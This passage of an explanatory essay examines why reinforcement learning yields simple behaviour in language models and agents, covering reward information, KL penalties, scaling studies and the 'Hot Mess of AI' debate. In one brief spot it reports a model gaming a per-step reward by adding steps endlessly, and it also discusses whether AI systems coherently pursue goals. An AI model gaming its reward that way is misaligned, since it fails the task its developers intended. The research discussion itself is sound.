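The result is also evidence against the idea that the learned change is simple mainly because the reward carries too little information. Training went through the 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so the rewards for the 90,000 attempts could carry up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the size of the 208-bit update. The reward could have specified a much more complicated change, but a very short one was enough because of what the model had learned in pretraining.

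### Choosing among familiar continuations

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, examined how reinforcement learning changes the text a model writes. They compared four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. For each token in the base model's solutions, they checked which token the trained version would have chosen.

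The base model and its reinforcement-learning-trained version disagreed on only 1.0% to 4.1% of tokens. Where they disagreed, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it was about the second most likely. Most disagreements occurred where the base model was uncertain, and its entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high there as elsewhere.

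The researchers then let the base model write solutions but replaced its token with the trained version's wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained version's accuracy exactly, because each model always picks its most likely token, so the replacements recreate the trained version's text. In a more informative test, they used the trained version's choices only where the base model was uncertain. This recovered all of the gain for one pair of models and much of it for others, so the base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where reinforcement learning matters.

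Akgül and colleagues also built a method that collects all its attempts before training begins. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 50 problems that it solves only some of the time. At the uncertain points, training makes tokens from successful attempts more likely and tokens from failed attempts less likely. The 1,000 pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, not counting what the researchers learned from a small validation set when choosing settings. On a test of 500 MATH problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights improved from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two published versions of the same model, trained with full reinforcement learning, scored 65.6% and 73.2%.

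They conclude that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the model can already produce and does not teach it new abilities. Their evidence is strong for mathematics problems of this kind. But the change may not be simple even if it affects few tokens, because the rule that determines which tokens to change could be long. An adapter with less than 0.5% of the model's weights could reproduce the trained versions' accuracy. That is still millions of weights, so it sets only a loose upper limit on the length of the rule.

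### Disputes about the bit count

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the one-bit limit but argues that every bit of reward is relevant to the task being trained, while most of the information in pretraining text is not. This would explain why models sometimes improve greatly in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning. The essay argues that such rapid improvement is possible only when the desired behaviour is a few bits away from the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, for example. Developers therefore often train the model first on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that some of its attempts will succeed.

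Tan and colleagues directly measured how much information each kind of training stores. They trained the same adapter, with 2.2 million weights, on a small Qwen model, using either supervised training or GRPO. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy on three-digit addition. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples after supervised training, and about 57 after GRPO. GRPO stored some information about particular answers because the model already got most of the sums right, and a rewarded attempt includes the whole answer. The one-bit limit applies to what the reward can add, but training can still reinforce answers the model often gives.

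GRPO failed, however, when the model could not already produce the answer. The researchers planted secret codes in the training data that the model could learn only from the correct answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none of either. Even for the most frequent two-digit codes, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 guesses at each code were right. A random eight-digit code would take tens of millions of guesses. The reward limited what GRPO learned here, since the adapter had plenty of space and supervised training could use it.

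Other kinds of feedback can supply more information. Ord notes that a graded reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory contain 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. A reward for each step or token raises the limit further. Thinking Machines warns that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An agent that learns to predict its surroundings, for example, could learn much more from each episode.

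If the information in the reward determines how large an adapter must be, richer feedback should require larger adapters. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, by using GRPO to train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. One version rewarded the final answer, another each step, and a third each token, based on the probability a larger model assigned to that token. The model solved about 37.5% of the test problems before training.

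| Reward | Accuracy with a rank-one adapter | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Each step (best result) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Larger adapters did not do consistently better with any of the rewards. When the model was rewarded for each step, accuracy later fell to zero because the model learned to keep adding steps and never gave a final answer. Gernitis concludes that the adapter size a model needs depends on how training proceeds, not on the information in the reward.

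However, the experiment was probably too small to rule out the information account. Each run had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-one adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on a similar-sized model stored about 2.3 million bits. If each token's reward supplied one useful bit, the smallest adapter could have held nearly all the information.

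### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Some training methods explicitly limit how far the model can move from its starting point, the reference policy. They subtract β × KL(π‖π₀) from the average reward, where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the best policy is then

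π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp[r(x,y)/β] / Z(x)

for a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x,y). Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The result follows from rewriting the objective for each prompt as

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, because the KL divergence is zero only then.

The formula has the same form as the policy compression rule, but the reference policy, unlike P(a), depends on the prompt. Under a strong penalty, a language model returns to the pretrained model's behaviour on that prompt, which may be very complicated. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the policy can move from the pretrained model without limiting how complex the policy can be.

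Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, the first three of which are correct. The table adds each policy's divergence from the reference, in bits.

| Policy | Probabilities of the five answers | Success rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Best policy when exp(1/β) = 9 | 0.18, 0.40, 0.32, 0.05, 0.05 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
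| Reference without the wrong answers | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| First answer every time | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 3.3 bits |

Without a penalty, all policies that give only correct answers are equally good, including the last two. With a penalty, the best policy approaches the one in the third row as β gets smaller. Of all the policies that give only correct answers, the third-row policy is the closest to the reference policy, and it keeps the relative frequencies of the correct answers. It departs from the reference by log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the reference policy's success rate. At a success rate of 1%, that is 6.6 bits, the same as the information in a single success.

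In practice, a network may not be able to produce exactly the best policy. Dymetman argues that a small β, which means a weak penalty, can then favour a very narrow policy even though the best one is varied. In the same example, one policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original balance among the correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. The second policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.06.

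Not all published training methods include the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with the penalty, but in 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues recommended dropping it, as did Yu and colleagues. The Thinking Machines experiments had no penalty. Morris and colleagues used none on GSM8K and a penalty with coefficient β = 0.001 on the harder problems. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, so the penalty barely limits how far a policy can move to earn the reward.

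### Staying close without a penalty

Models can stay near the reference policy even when nothing in the objective requires it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights. They compared supervised training with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities.

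The KL divergence from the reference policy, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four training methods on the science questions to find out why reinforcement learning stayed closer to the reference. Two methods trained the model on its own current attempts, and two on a fixed set of outside answers. One method in each pair also used wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts stayed closer to the reference at the same accuracy, whether or not they used wrong answers. Wrong answers can still matter for performance. When Akgül and colleagues trained on a fixed set of the base model's attempts, removing the failures roughly halved the gain.

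The five-answer example suggests why training on a model's own attempts keeps it close to the pretrained model. If the model samples answers and keeps only the correct ones, the three correct answers appear in proportions of 20, 44 and 36 percent, exactly as in the closest fully correct policy. A supervised dataset might contain only the first answer, and training on it would move the model much further from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy the model can represent. One condition, which neural networks generally don't meet, is that the model can also represent any mixture of two policies it can represent.

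This result is compatible with Dymetman's point that the reward alone does not distinguish among correct policies. The path of training determines which correct policy the model learns, just as the path of gradient descent determined which solution it found to w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

Training does not always lead to the closest policy. Suppose a simple policy has a separate adjustable score for each of the five answers. Ordinary policy-gradient steps raise the scores of common correct answers faster than those of rare ones. When the policy reaches 90% accuracy, the second answer makes up more than half of the correct answers, up from 44%.

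The image experiment also shows that reinforcement learning does not find the correct policy closest to the original network. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers. A network trained on those labels by supervised learning forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. How close a network stays to the original therefore depends on which answers it learns to give, and supervised learning can also keep it close.

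Shenfeld and colleagues also examined a report by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, and traced this to the 16-bit number format, which rounds very small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well, but the updates were no longer sparse. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned, since full training can change weights throughout the network to produce an improvement that a tiny adapter could also produce.

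Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier models, so it is unclear whether their result holds at that scale. Even if it does, preferring policies near the pretrained model is different from preferring simple ones. Suppose the pretrained model follows the arbitrary twenty-digit table and a few of its entries earn no reward. The closest fully rewarded policy is the same table with those entries corrected, even if a one-line rule would earn just as much.

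## Whether behaviour becomes simpler or more complex as networks grow

The rival explanations of simple behaviour predict different results if researchers train networks that differ only in size on the same task, with the same examples and feedback.

| Cause of simple behaviour | Only the network grows | Only the feedback gets richer |
|---|---|---|
| A binding cap on information | behaviour depends more on the state, until the task is exhausted | little change |
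| A simplicity bias | little change, or simpler functions | more complex functions where the data justify them |
| A limited training signal | little change | more complex behaviour |

In the two-state task, for example, an agent whose cap rises with its size would increase its policy complexity only up to 0.72 bits. A simplicity bias and a limited training signal both predict little change with size, so researchers have to vary the feedback as well as the network's size to tell them apart.

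Most studies of larger agents measure only reward. A higher reward can come from a more detailed policy or from a simpler one that works in more situations, so reward alone is not enough to tell which the network has learned.

### Adding weights to agents trained from scratch

Larger networks usually do better in supervised learning, but in deep reinforcement learning they have often done worse. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists remedies, including new network designs, mixtures of experts and the gradual removal of weights during training.

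In *SimBa*, a 2025 conference paper, Lee, Hwang and colleagues propose that the networks used in neural agents need a stronger simplicity bias. Their design rescales each input by its running mean and spread, adds residual connections, and applies layer normalisation. Teney and colleagues had already found that residual connections and layer normalisation keep the functions computed by networks with random weights simple.

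To measure the bias, Lee and colleagues calculate a simplicity score before any training:

- They give the network random weights and feed it 90,000 points from a square grid. The outputs form a greyscale picture.
- They split the picture into waves of different frequencies and calculate the average frequency c, counting stronger waves more.
- They repeat this for 100 sets of random weights and average the values of 1/c.

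If a picture has a wave of strength 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of strength 1 at frequency 5, c is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2, which adds 0.5 to the average. If the strengths are swapped, c is 4 and the contribution falls to 0.25. A high score therefore means the untrained network's output tends to change slowly from point to point.

Each agent has an actor network, which is its policy, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. Lee and colleagues widened both, from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, on three tasks with a simulated humanoid. Agents with plain networks performed worse as the networks grew, while agents with the SimBa design kept improving.

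Lee and colleagues also compared 12 designs with about 4.5 million weights each. The simplicity score had a correlation of 0.54 with reward across all of them, and 0.79 among those that rescaled their inputs as SimBa does. Because the networks were about the same size, differences in storage capacity cannot explain these correlations. But the score is an imperfect guide to reward, since removing the input rescaling raised the score and lowered the reward. They suspect that the score misses the benefit of rescaling because it is measured at evenly spaced test points.

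The score also describes untrained two-input networks rather than a trained humanoid policy. The experiment shows that designs with a stronger initial bias tend to make better use of extra weights, but it doesn't show that larger agents learn simpler behaviour.

Enlarging the actor and the critic separately tested capacity more directly. A larger critic generally improved performance, while a larger actor tended to reduce it. If the actor had been too small to represent a good policy, extra weights should have helped. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actor has a simpler function to learn than the critic. Larger networks therefore seem to help these agents mainly by improving their estimates of reward.

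### Stable training as a rival explanation

SimbaV2, a successor designed by many of the same researchers, achieved better results without relying on the simplicity score. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute its success to stable training. An agent's data change as its behaviour changes, so a large network can fit its early experience too closely and then adapt poorly. SimbaV2 keeps the size of most weights and internal features fixed, which stops some layers from learning much faster than others.

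With a critic of 0.3 million weights, the original SimBa and SimbaV2 performed about equally well on five difficult humanoid tasks. As the critic grew to 17.8 million weights, SimBa levelled off but SimbaV2 continued to improve. A plateau can therefore reflect a training problem even when an agent could still earn more reward.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged the original SimBa network and found that its performance fell beyond about 17 million weights. They then removed a share of the connections at random before training and left the rest of the method unchanged. The thinned networks kept improving with size. On the hardest tasks, thinned versions of a network with 109 million weights scored up to 40% higher than the full version.

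Ma and colleagues counted how many independent patterns the critic's features contained, up to a maximum of 256. On one humanoid task, the count fell when they enlarged the full network from 4.5 million to 109 million weights, and rose as they removed more connections. By this measure, the larger network had a simpler internal representation, but it also performed worse. Simplicity that appears as a network grows can therefore be a sign of failed training rather than a useful bias.

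### Larger agents that play worse

Other reinforcement learning methods have similar problems. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the scores of two standard methods, DQN and Rainbow, fell consistently as their networks grew, and attributes this to faulty gradients. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn from screen images, and reports that enlarging only the layer that receives the processed image reduced performance nearly as much as enlarging the whole network.

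None of the three explanations predicts that an agent will get worse just because its network has more weights. The larger network can still represent the better policy, but training fails to find it.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) describes a case where the structure of the task contributes to the failure. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself. In Connect Four, larger networks judged positions more accurately, but the improvement stopped as they approached perfect play. This pattern would be expected under a binding cap.

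In Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, agents became stronger up to a certain size and then weaker. The larger agents judged late positions better but important early positions worse. In most games, early positions are the most common because play branches out from the opening. In these two games, many lines of play also lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are very common too, although they matter little for winning. Reaching perfect play does not explain why the agents stopped improving, since Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger still.

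Neumann and Gros also found that agents learned positions in order of frequency. In Connect Four, the most common positions are early ones, which take a conventional solver the longest to evaluate. This need not contradict the idea that networks learn simple things first, because solving time measures the difficulty of finding an answer rather than the answer's length. The opening position may need an enormous search, yet its value is a single number that a network can memorise.

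### Repetition in language-model agents

A language model starts with a policy learned from text, so its habits may have a different origin. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. In the main task, a model repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards. Before each press, it sees its earlier presses and their rewards, then writes a short explanation of its reasoning. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one.

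To test for repetition, the researchers wrote the history themselves, generating random presses and then repeating the last one up to 100 times. With ten buttons, the repeated one was the best choice only 10% of the time, but the smallest model chose the most frequent button in 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the largest. More repetitions made the smallest model more certain of its choice and the largest less certain.

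This resembles the repetition that policy compression predicts and that people showed under time pressure. But in that theory the habit comes from the agent's own behaviour, whereas in this experiment the researchers wrote the history. The history is also part of the state, so a model that copies whichever button it repeats is responding strongly to the state.

The formula for policy complexity shows how strongly. Suppose each of the ten buttons is equally often the repeated one, and a model copies it 96% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. Then

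I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = 3.32 − 0.37 = 2.95 bits

With ten buttons, policy complexity can be at most 3.32 bits. Copying the most frequent action is a simple rule, but its policy complexity is close to that maximum, so it is not evidence of a cap on bits per decision. An agent with a very tight cap would press the same button regardless of which one the history repeated.

Imitation of text is a more likely cause. Text often continues a pattern that it has repeated many times, so a model trained to predict text may learn to do the same. Schmied and colleagues note that agents trained to imitate recorded behaviour show a similar bias, and they suggest that supervised pretraining produces it in language models.

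The researchers then trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning on the button task. When the history contained no more than ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. The number of weights did not change, so a lack of storage cannot explain the original bias. The training only partly removed the bias, which remained strong when the history contained many repetitions.

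The largest model tended instead to choose the button with the highest reward among those it had already tried, and stopped exploring too soon. With ten buttons, 50 presses and the chance to reason in writing, the 2-billion-weight model tried 40% of the buttons on average, while the 9- and 27-billion-weight models both tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

"Copy the most frequent action" and "choose the best action so far" are both short rules. The larger model uses relevant information about rewards that the smaller one largely ignores, but its rule is hardly more complicated.

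The largest model could also work out a better policy than the one it followed. When asked to apply a standard method that gives little-tried buttons a bonus for uncertainty, it calculated the right button 87% of the time. Yet when its calculation was correct, it chose the button the method recommended only 21% of the time, and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time. Missing information cannot explain the error, because the model had already written the relevant information into its context.

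Changing the feedback improved results without adding weights. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Supervised training on 32,000 runs of the standard method produced results comparable to that method's. The limited-signal explanation predicts these improvements, but they are also compatible with a simplicity bias, since new feedback changes which simple rules fit.

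Schmied and colleagues measured how often models chose each kind of action, but they did not measure policy complexity, I(S;A). To calculate it, researchers would need the model's action probabilities across a set of contexts, and the result would depend on which contexts they chose and how often each occurred. They would have to compare models of different sizes on the same contexts, because if each model created its own history, a change in I(S;A) could come from the histories instead of the policy.

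### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how predictable models are by asking them the same questions many times. It splits each model's error into bias, the part that remains after averaging its answers, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

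This share can rise while a model improves. The table uses squared error, one of the measures the researchers tried, for a question whose correct answer is A.

| Answers over many attempts | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|
| always B | 2.0 | 0% |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1.0 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 90% |

If the model answers correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the bias part of the error is 2(1 − p)² and the variance part is 2p(1 − p). The share from variance is then p. A model that makes one-fifth as many mistakes as another can therefore get a much worse score for consistency.

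Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on general-knowledge questions. They ranked the questions' difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about them, since longer reasoning went with lower accuracy. Total error fell as the models grew, at every level of difficulty. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

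The dispute over these results is mainly about how far the effect of size generalises. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. In Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. One of the paper's researchers replied that incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in two of the three settings. But one of these was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by their impression of them, and the other used small networks trained on an artificial task. The third setting tested ordinary language models and gave the mixed result described above.

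The artificial task is useful because the researchers trained every network themselves. Transformers of different sizes learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error varied from run to run. Because the procedure has a short description and the larger networks followed it more accurately, their less consistent errors are not evidence that they had learned a more complicated rule.

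Reasoning length had a much clearer effect than model size. Across several tasks, models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, although average accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that does not depend on the model. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make more of them look plausible.

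The experiments do not rule out this explanation, but they show that longer reasoning is not always harmful. With a larger reasoning budget, models were more accurate and their errors were usually slightly more consistent. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning gives models more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

### Simple rules over many steps

An agent whose network has learned a simple function can still behave erratically, because it applies the function repeatedly. Each action changes the next state, so a small early difference can lead to a very different result.

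A rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time, can be written in one line and involves no chance. But if two starting numbers differ by one millionth, the gap between them doubles at every step and exceeds half the range after 19 steps. Someone who knows the starting number only to within one millionth therefore cannot predict where the sequence will be by then.

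Randomness can also build up over many steps. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 steps. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance generally accumulates unless something corrects it. If each step adds an independent random error with variance v, the total variance after 100 steps is 100v. If the agent also halves its existing error at each step, the total variance never exceeds about 1.33v. An agent that follows a simple rule can therefore still become unpredictable if it doesn't correct its errors.

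Averaging several attempts is another form of correction. In a test with OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo the first one.

Hägele and colleagues also argue that only a tiny fraction of possible systems consistently pursue a fixed goal, so training is unlikely to produce one easily. RobertM replies in an essay that systems that write grammatical English are also very rare, yet training reliably produces them. Rarity would matter if training picked systems at random, but developers select strongly for agents that complete long tasks.

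Such an agent can reach a predictable outcome through unpredictable actions. Suppose it has to walk ten blocks east and ten blocks north. There are 184,756 shortest routes, and if it picks one at random, it will still arrive on time, but an observer would need about 17.5 bits of information to know its route in advance. A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes a related point about games in which the best strategy is to choose moves at random. A measure that compares moves would count a perfect player of such a game as inconsistent.

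Predictable actions can also lead to unpredictable outcomes, as when an agent always presses the same button on a machine that pays at random. Wu and Sims report that their simpler policies gave more variable results across training runs with different random seeds. They attribute this to the policies' actions being more random and depending less on the state. In their cliff task, however, they describe the variation as larger for more complex policies, so even these small agents show no consistent pattern.

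### What else changes with size

Few of these comparisons change only the number of weights. Developers often give the larger models in a family more training text or different fine-tuning, and sometimes train the smaller ones on the outputs of a larger model. Differences in behaviour between the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion weights may therefore come partly from their training rather than their capacity.

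Agents trained by trial and error raise a related problem because they produce their own data. A larger AlphaZero network plays differently from a smaller one, so it trains on different positions even if it plays the same number of games. Neumann and Gros could partly control for this in Connect Four by testing all the networks on positions with known correct values, but the networks had still learned from different games.

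A larger network also does more computation on each example, and a deeper one can carry out more steps before it acts. As parity shows, extra layers can make possible a policy that needs only one bit per decision. If a larger network then behaves in a more complex way, the cause may be its greater depth rather than its larger storage.

Results from the stronger Oware agents suggest that training settings that suit one network size may not suit another. Networks given equal amounts of training can also be at different stages, since larger networks sometimes memorise before they generalise. In fine-tuning, larger Qwen models needed smaller updates to reach most of their possible improvement, so the same procedure may change a large model's behaviour more than a small one's.
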